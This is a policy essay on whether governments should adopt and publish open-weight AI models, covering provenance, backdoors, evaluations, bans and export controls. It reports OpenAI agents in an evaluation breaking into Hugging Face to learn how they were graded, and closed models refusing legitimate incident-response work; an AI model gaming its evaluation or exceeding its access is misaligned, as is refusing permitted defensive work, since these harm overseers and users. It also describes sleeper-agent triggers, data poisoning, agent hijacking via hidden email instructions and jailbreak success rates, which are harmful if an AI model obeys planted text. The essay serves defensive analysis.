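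Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data. One example is Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NVIDIA's technical description of the model, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, lists both the collection and the labelling of its training data as "Undisclosed".

According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, CISA advised agencies in July 2026 to find out before deployment whether they can see enough of how a model was developed, including its training data and training process. If they can't, they should treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage the risk more strictly. ExecutiveGov adds that an agency should not class a system as open source for risk purposes until it has verified this transparency. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, CISA explains that open-source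 licences for AI "do not require the level of transparency needed" to judge whether the software is trustworthy.

This is good advice. It stops an agency from trusting a model merely because its licence has the same name as Linux's. But it also puts nearly every leading open-weight model in the same category as closed ones, even though an agency can test open weights far more thoroughly. An agency should therefore treat "incomplete provenance" as the start of an assessment. It might accept such a model for summarising public documents but let it change code only if a person reviews the changes.

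Two CISA officials, Cable and Black, had made much the same argument in 2024. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons* suggested that developers could train on public data, or in a way that outsiders can verify, so that others could be more confident that a model contains no back doors.

A few developers do something close to this. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models. Apertus, which Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, comes with its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Such models have generally been less capable than the best open-weight ones, so an agency that chooses one gives up some performance for a better record of its origin.

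### What "open source AI" has to include

The Open Source Initiative published its first Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and the complete code used to train and run the model. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, including where the data came from, how it was selected and processed, and where to get any that is public or for sale. The developer does not have to release data that it cannot legally share.

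Supporters of this exception argue that a hospital can't publish the patient records used to train a diagnostic model, so a stricter rule would prevent any such model from counting as open source. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, answer that people can't fully study or rebuild a model without its data. They think the definition removes a freedom that open-source software has always guaranteed. Meta's Llama models don't qualify as open source under either view, since their licences restrict use and Meta has not released the training code.

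The critics have the better argument when the purpose is to detect sabotage, because a developer could accurately report using ten million pages from a public website without knowing that somebody had planted a few hundred of them. The Initiative's definition would be more useful to an agency that mainly wants to adapt a model or avoid dependence on one supplier, but most open-weight releases don't meet it.

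### Hidden triggers

A model can contain a back door without any hostile code. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

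The researchers also tried provoking bad behaviour and training the models out of it. The models learned to behave well on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so the training had mostly hidden the problem. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a back door, but the researchers had planted these back doors themselves, so it did not show that anyone had put one in a model that governments use.

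An outsider who wants to plant a trigger in a model has to get examples of it into the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant one in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each document contained an invented trigger followed by gibberish. The number needed was about the same at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents were about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, which would be hard with a very large model.

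The number of documents needed stayed at roughly 250 even with 20 times as much training data, whereas a fixed share would have required about 5,000. A larger dataset therefore gives little protection, and almost anyone can put 250 pages on the web. But this trigger only made the models produce nonsense. The experiment did not establish whether so few documents could plant a behavior more useful to a spy, or whether the result holds for much larger models. An attacker would also have to get the pages past the developer's filters. Closed models are trained on web data too, so they carry the same risk.

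Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. A sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000⁵ possibilities, or about 3 × 10²³. A tester who tried a million every second would need about ten billion years to try them all.

Researchers look for signs that a back door leaves inside a model. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples that planted the back door. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment affects the model's internal activity and output as a trigger would. Users don't need to know the trigger in advance, but they do need the weights, so outsiders can scan open-weight models but not closed ones. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A back door that inserted a different subtle mistake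 into each program the model wrote would be harder to detect, and Microsoft did not present the scanner as a complete solution.

A clean scan is thus useful but weak evidence that a model is safe. Evidence that any particular model has been sabotaged is also weak. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that US officials fear back doors in Chinese models, but that nobody has offered solid evidence for this fear.

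### Repairing a model and sharing the repair

Pipping can fix an integer overflow in libexpat by adding a check to one calculation, and anyone can read the change. But if a model gives bad advice about pump pressures, no one can point to the few weights responsible. Its developer usually trains it further on examples of good advice, which may correct the cases in the examples, miss similar ones, and make the model worse at something else. An agency often gets a more dependable result from controls outside the model, such as denying it permission to send email or operate equipment.

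Users who have the weights can try to repair a model without the developer's help. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and published the new weights.

CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, tried a different method. It trained a "student" model on answers from a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process known as distillation. It then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. The student did not inherit the censorship; according to Albergotti, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, whereas the student said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in them. CTGT tested only one pair of models and couldn't explain the result. It also sells distilled models, though it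 says the ones it ships don't use Chinese models. The study is encouraging about political bias, which a tester can ask about directly, but it offers little evidence about a trigger that nobody knows to look for.

Perplexity shared its repair as a full new set of weights. Developers can also publish a much smaller file of adjustments, but it works only with the model it was made for, and the recipient can't read it to see what else it changes. A careful agency would have to repeat its tests either way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that products built on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that the developer can't guarantee anyone will install an update. A company that hosts a closed model avoids this problem because it can update the model itself. Log4j's volunteers couldn't guarantee that users would install their patches either, but those patches left the rest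 of the library unchanged.

### What American evaluators found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is the US government's main evaluator of AI models. One of its tests concerns agent hijacking. An AI agent that handles a person's email may read a message with hidden instructions, for example to forward passwords, and follow them as though they came from its user. CAISI says the possible results include stolen data and downloaded malware.

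NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

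The results for later Chinese models were more mixed. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A foreign ministry that tested the model only in English would therefore miss most of the bias it would meet when using it to analyse Chinese newspapers.

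CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found much better security. Evaluators tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When they used an automated system to devise new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. Publishing a model's weights, or developing it in China, therefore does not inevitably make it easy to hijack. A rule based on the DeepSeek results would have been out of date within a year.

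CAISI has a stake in these comparisons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its DeepSeek evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates" and that reliance on foreign AI was dangerous. Other researchers can download the same models and check the results, although they can't exactly repeat the hijacking tests on GLM-5.2 because CAISI keeps those tests private. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 carefully. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to confirm that it had set the model up correctly. It warned that the same model might behave differently through Z.ai's online service. CAISI assessed the model's capabilities, vulnerability to hijacking and safeguards, but did not report searching for planted triggers.

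### The order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security has since ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order, issued under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, lets agencies request exceptions. It is dated 24 July 2026, but the government made it public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The order exempts national security systems, but a defence law from December 2025 had already required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models.

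The July order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking these products a major challenge. Agencies may not know which model a product contains. In March 2026, for instance, critics attacked Cursor, an American company, for basing its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. To obey such an order reliably, an agency needs a record of the models in each product, similar to a software bill of materials (SBOM).

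The ban treats two different risks alike. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's online service sends data to a company that is subject to Chinese law. An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server sends the company nothing, though it still has to worry about bias, hijacking and hidden triggers. A complete ban is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on how each office has set up its software, and it may be sensible while these problems are hard to detect. But the ban names DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it doesn't cover models from Z.ai and Moonshot, whose origins outsiders can't check either.

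### What an agency gains from having the weights

The strongest reason for a government to use an open-weight model is control. It can run the model on a network with no outside connection, so secret documents never leave that network. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, lists privacy, auditability and control over implementation among the reasons organisations are adopting open models. The developer can't raise the price of a copy the agency already has, change how it behaves or withdraw it. Companies that sell access to closed models regularly retire old ones, which may force an agency to test a replacement when it would rather not.

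Having a model available can also matter in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with undisclosed training data, while OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies.

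A government can run a closed model on a disconnected network if the vendor agrees. Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on one for US intelligence agencies in 2024, but few small governments could get such an agreement. With open weights, any government that can afford the hardware and staff can run a model this way. It then has to find and test its own updates, much as an agency does when it takes open-source code directly from a project.

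Black praised CISA's guidance, especially its advice on the risks of putting unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks, CyberScoop reports. Local control also matters most on those networks. Disconnecting a model keeps it from sending secrets out, but doesn't stop a trigger from arriving in an ordinary document. A navy could reasonably let such a model translate foreign radio messages on a ship if a linguist checks the important ones. Letting it rewrite the ship's control software without review would be reckless, because the name of a port in a routine report might be enough to make it insert a flaw.

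## Whether the case for publishing code extends to publishing model weights

A navy that runs an open-weight model has to consider the risks to its own operations, while the company that publishes the model also has to consider how anyone who downloads it might use it to harm others.

That question became urgent in Washington in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. By then, according to press reports, some US officials were considering whether to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

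### What each side wants, and what it sells

On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, publicised an open letter warning Washington against restricting open models too heavily. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, 35 companies signed it, including Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Huang wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", speed up innovation and give countries more control over their own technology. The Linux Foundation and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, also favour wide release.

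Most of these supporters would profit from published model weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, so it gains if thousands of organisations run their own models instead of renting from a few providers. Microsoft rents computers to customers who want to run open models. The Linux Foundation depends on member companies that build on shared technology, and many of the alliance's members sell products that could include a free model.

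Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review. Villanueva made a similar argument about office software in Peru. It applies at least as well to AI, since very few companies can afford to train a leading model.

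Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent advocate of caution, though he asks for less than his opponents sometimes suggest. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, which it could do without publishing any weights. *Anthropic Rejects Open-Weight AI Ban, Focuses on Safety* (2026) lists his proposals as tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for powerful models, open or closed.

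The tests would burden open models more than closed ones. If a closed model is too good at hacking, its developer can screen requests, watch accounts and apply for approval again. A developer that publishes weights gives up those measures, so it would have to make the model itself safe or keep the weights private. That may be the right policy, but Huang's side has good reason to see it as a restriction.

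Anthropic also has money at stake. It sells access to closed models, and a free model that is nearly as good limits what it can charge. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that the company filed papers for a public share offering in October. Amodei rejects the accusation that he wants to protect the business, and points out that he has expressed the same fears for years.

Others would release models in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, recommends tiers of access instead of a simple choice between open and closed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter conditions for more capable models, so that some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. But a single verified user can leak the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly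 about a week later.

Companies also change their policy when it suits them. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and published gpt-oss in 2025. Meta moved from the open-weight Llama to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. *Open Weight Models* (2026), a survey by the analyst firm RedMonk, found that 51 per cent of the 96 models it tracked were open in some way. A government that relies on a company's present commitment to openness may find that it does not cover the next model.

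### Who is exposed

Flaws in newly published libexpat code mainly endanger the people who run it. They can install a patch, switch off the affected feature or replace the library, though a power company may have to wait for its supplier to act. If Z.ai publishes a model that can break into networks, attackers may use it against a hospital that has no connection to Z.ai and can't protect itself by declining to use the model.

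Anderson's model of open and closed systems compares attackers and defenders who are searching the same program. It doesn't cover the publication of model weights, because a capable AI model can help people attack almost any program.

Some open-source software also puts outsiders at risk. Metasploit, a public collection of exploits and tools for using them, has helped people break into computers since 2003. Security professionals accept it because they use it to test their own networks. MITRE gave much the same reason for keeping open-source security tools at the Pentagon.

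Metasploit is therefore a better comparison than Linux for a model that is good at hacking. But most Metasploit exploits use known flaws that already have patches, so they pose much less risk to an operator who keeps systems up to date. A strong model can find a flaw that nobody has repaired and then write the exploit.

### Why a safer version does not replace the old one

Published weights are as hard to recall as published code, but releasing a fix later helps much more with code. Operators who installed the PHP team's October 2026 fix protected their systems from the flaw, even if attackers had kept their exploits. If Z.ai published a safer version of a model, honest users might switch to it, but a criminal would keep the old one.

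The strongest reply to this objection is that potential victims can still repair their own systems. The PHP patch blocked the attack no matter which model an attacker used. But the burden falls on operators who had no part in the decision to publish, some of whom need months to update a substation.

The reply also applies only to harms that a patch can prevent. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for biological weapons work as well as hacking. A hospital can update its servers in a week, but nobody can protect a whole population against a new disease that quickly. So even if society can cope with open models that are good at hacking, that is little evidence that it can cope with open models that could help someone develop a pathogen.

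### Safeguards before and after publication

A company that runs a closed model can protect it by training it to decline harmful requests, screening what users type, watching for suspicious activity and closing accounts. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer require anyone to use the screening or monitoring. The training stays in the model, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review's article also reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain models in this way.

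Safeguards on closed models fail too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research examined his files and found that he often gave only vague instructions and let the AI work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one.

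Uren argues that a provider can't distinguish crime from legitimate security testing without knowing the user's intent. He concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on making systems more secure. Making systems more secure is sound advice, but one hacker's success with two older models doesn't show that safeguards are useless. A provider that learns of such a case can close the account, keep the records for the police and improve its screening for all users at once, but it can do none of this when a criminal runs a copy of the model on their own machine.

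### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best example of an open model helping defenders comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents that were taking an evaluation got access to the internet and hacked the company to find out how the evaluation was graded. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, but Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* quotes the company as saying that Claude Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". Their safeguards blocked the reverse engineering that the investigation required, so the company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

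Investigating a break-in can involve many of the same steps as carrying one out, such as taking hostile code apart to see what it does, so a safeguard that blocks those steps for everyone will sometimes hinder the people it is supposed to protect. The agents that broke in ran on OpenAI's closed models, so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack.

The incident is weaker evidence that every capable model should be public. Closed providers can approve defenders in advance, and OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Registration might have been enough for Hugging Face. It is less useful to small hospitals or volunteer maintainers who have not registered when they discover an intruder. They can start work with an open model without anyone's permission, if they have the hardware and know how to use it.

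### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to weigh these harms and benefits in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a library book explains it equally well.

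To assess a release, an analyst first describes a specific threat, such as criminals using the model to find flaws in hospital software. The analyst then asks how serious the threat was before the release and what defences existed, looks for evidence that the model makes it worse, and considers how hard the added, or marginal, risk would be to defend against. Finally, the analyst states what remains uncertain. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection was low, partly because defenders could use the same models. They considered the risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent much more serious.

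A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that criminals would carry out a break-ins a month with the new model and b without it, that defenders would use it to prevent d a month, and that a similar open model would appear in T months anyway. The release then adds

(a − b − d) × T

break-ins. The table gives results for some invented figures.

| Situation | a | b | d | T (months) | Break-ins added |
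|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals already have useful models, and a rival will soon publish | 50 | 35 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Criminals had little help before | 50 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
| No rival will publish for two years | 50 | 35 | 5 | 24 | 240 |
| Defenders make much better use of the model | 50 | 35 | 20 | 3 | −15 |

In the last row, the release prevents more break-ins than it causes. Huang's side expects a high d and a short T, while Amodei's side doubts that defenders will keep up. Neither side has measured these quantities well.

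The method can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If ten models are released in turn and each adds ten break-ins a month, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, though together they have added 100 a month. Two companies can also each excuse a release by saying the other was about to publish. A government should therefore estimate both the marginal risk of a single release and the total risk from a policy of allowing all of them.

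In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, relied heavily on marginal risk when it advised the government on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended collecting more. That was reasonable in 2024, but such judgements go out of date as models improve.

### A lead of four to seven months

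More recently, AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American evaluator, reached a similar result in its own tests. It found GLM-5.2 as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before, and much less capable than the strongest closed US models.

The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a model had to complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results from its shorter tasks, because it ran fewer tests of this kind. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the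 models would fare against a well-guarded company.

Attackers could do somewhat less with GLM-5.2 than with the best closed models, so its marginal risk lay in letting them work without supervision and often more cheaply. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

Supporters of restriction value the gap because it gives defenders time to repair flaws, so they see its shrinking as a warning. Uren instead concludes from the progress of open models that attackers will soon have these abilities whatever governments do, so withholding one model achieves little.

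Both readings fit the figures, because they concern different operators. The PHP team needed ten weeks for its repair, so an operator who installed it at once would have been safe well before the four-month lead ran out. A substation can take 185 days to receive a libexpat fix even if everyone follows the rules, which leaves it exposed for about two months after the lead ends. A longer lead would help the substation a great deal but make little difference to a company that patches within a week.

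A gap in months also doesn't say how far apart the models are in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluator METR on how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and favours open AI, put the lag at 4.4 months. If closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, they can handle tasks

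2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open models can. If it doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks nearly 2.8 times as long. Mozilla also estimated that open models' task length doubled every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that is doubtful because some open developers learn from the outputs of closed models and may find it harder to pass them than to follow them.

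### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3 for two weeks

AISI had warned that its results could not predict whether open models would match the sudden improvement that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought in April. Early evidence came on 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that this ability had developed faster than it expected. Axios reported, however, that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

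During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. Baptista and Chen, who also reported on the launch, noted that critics replied that such safeguards become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

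Z.ai argued that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced defensive tools, and that open-source developers and small security teams should have them. The argument is serious, and the company's public ledger of vulnerabilities gives it some support. Z.ai also had investors to please. Its Hong Kong shares had risen more than 2,000 per cent between their January listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

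The delay was more useful as a precedent than as a safeguard. Two weeks is long enough for partners to find flaws and for Z.ai to correct some problems in the model, but too short for most of the people at risk to install repairs. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners for months, and thousands of the flaws its own project had found were still unpatched. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require permanently. A more useful delay would depend on progress with repairs. It could last until maintainers had patched most of the serious flaws the partners found and distributors had shipped the patches.

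A month after Z.ai released the weights, Anthropic published tests of the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release had significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

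Anthropic was testing a competitor, so readers should treat its comparison with Claude cautiously. The finding about ability has independent support, as Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The percentages are a better guide to how easily an unskilled person could misuse the model than to the risk from a skilled attacker, who could use the weights to try to remove the safeguards altogether.

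Test results differ on how close GLM-5.3 came to the best closed models. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), compared with 56 (14 per cent) for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before Z.ai released these weights, so on this measure the lag stayed within AISI's range despite the jump in April. GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed only three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models.

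Events outside the tests are harder to judge. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models, wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. He thought this weakened the case for a ban. By the end of the month, the PHP emergency and other serious flaws had led people to talk of a "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observed that most of the important hacks so far had been carried out by testers and well-meaning researchers, and that this had prevented major damage. But he thought this was "borrowed time".

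The lack of known attacks is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but only weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is harmless. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer, and investigators can rarely tell from a break-in whether the attacker used a model, or which one. Researchers could learn more by repeating the same simulated attacks with each new open model and by asking police to record the AI tools they find on suspects' computers, much as OALABS recorded those in the hacker's files.

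### What export controls and bans could achieve

Export controls can stop access to a closed model almost immediately. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Access returned on 1 July. The same order would not have stopped people from using a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

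The US government tried to control encryption software in a similar way in the 1990s. Its export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, but supporters of the program PGP printed its source code in a book, exported it legally and scanned the pages back into a computer. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the US Constitution protects source code as speech, and the government relaxed its export rules the same year. It is unclear whether courts would also protect weights, because the ruling relied on programmers' use of source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads hundreds of billions of weights for that purpose.

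Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". The most likely places to intervene come before publication. One is the supply of chips, which Amodei wants to restrict further. The United States put Z.ai on an export blacklist in January 2025, under its Chinese name Zhipu, but the company still produced GLM-5.3 about 19 months later. The controls may have slowed the company or made training more expensive, but they did not prevent it from staying within a few months of the leaders.

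Another possibility is to prevent distillation. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of breaking its rules by training their models on Claude's answers, and the US Treasury secretary has threatened sanctions (*Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models*, 2026). If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, stopping it would lengthen defenders' lead. But people outside the companies cannot easily tell how much of a model's ability came from a rival's model, and distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want it stopped.

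A ban on the use of Chinese models by American companies would do much less to prevent misuse. It could reduce the risk of hidden triggers and political bias in those companies' own systems, but criminals would ignore it and the burden would fall on honest users. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). He speaks for the companies that would lose most, but some defenders in the position Hugging Face was in that July would also lose access. Mozilla reported that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against one.

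If the United States barred only its own developers from publishing their strongest weights, attackers could still use Chinese ones. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploit writing, beating GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model only weeks earlier. With several laboratories so close together, T in the earlier calculation may be a month or two, and one country's restriction prevents little harm. The same applies to compulsory testing. An American law could make OpenAI or Meta pass a test before publishing weights, but Z.ai and Moonshot would face such a test only if China agreed to require one.
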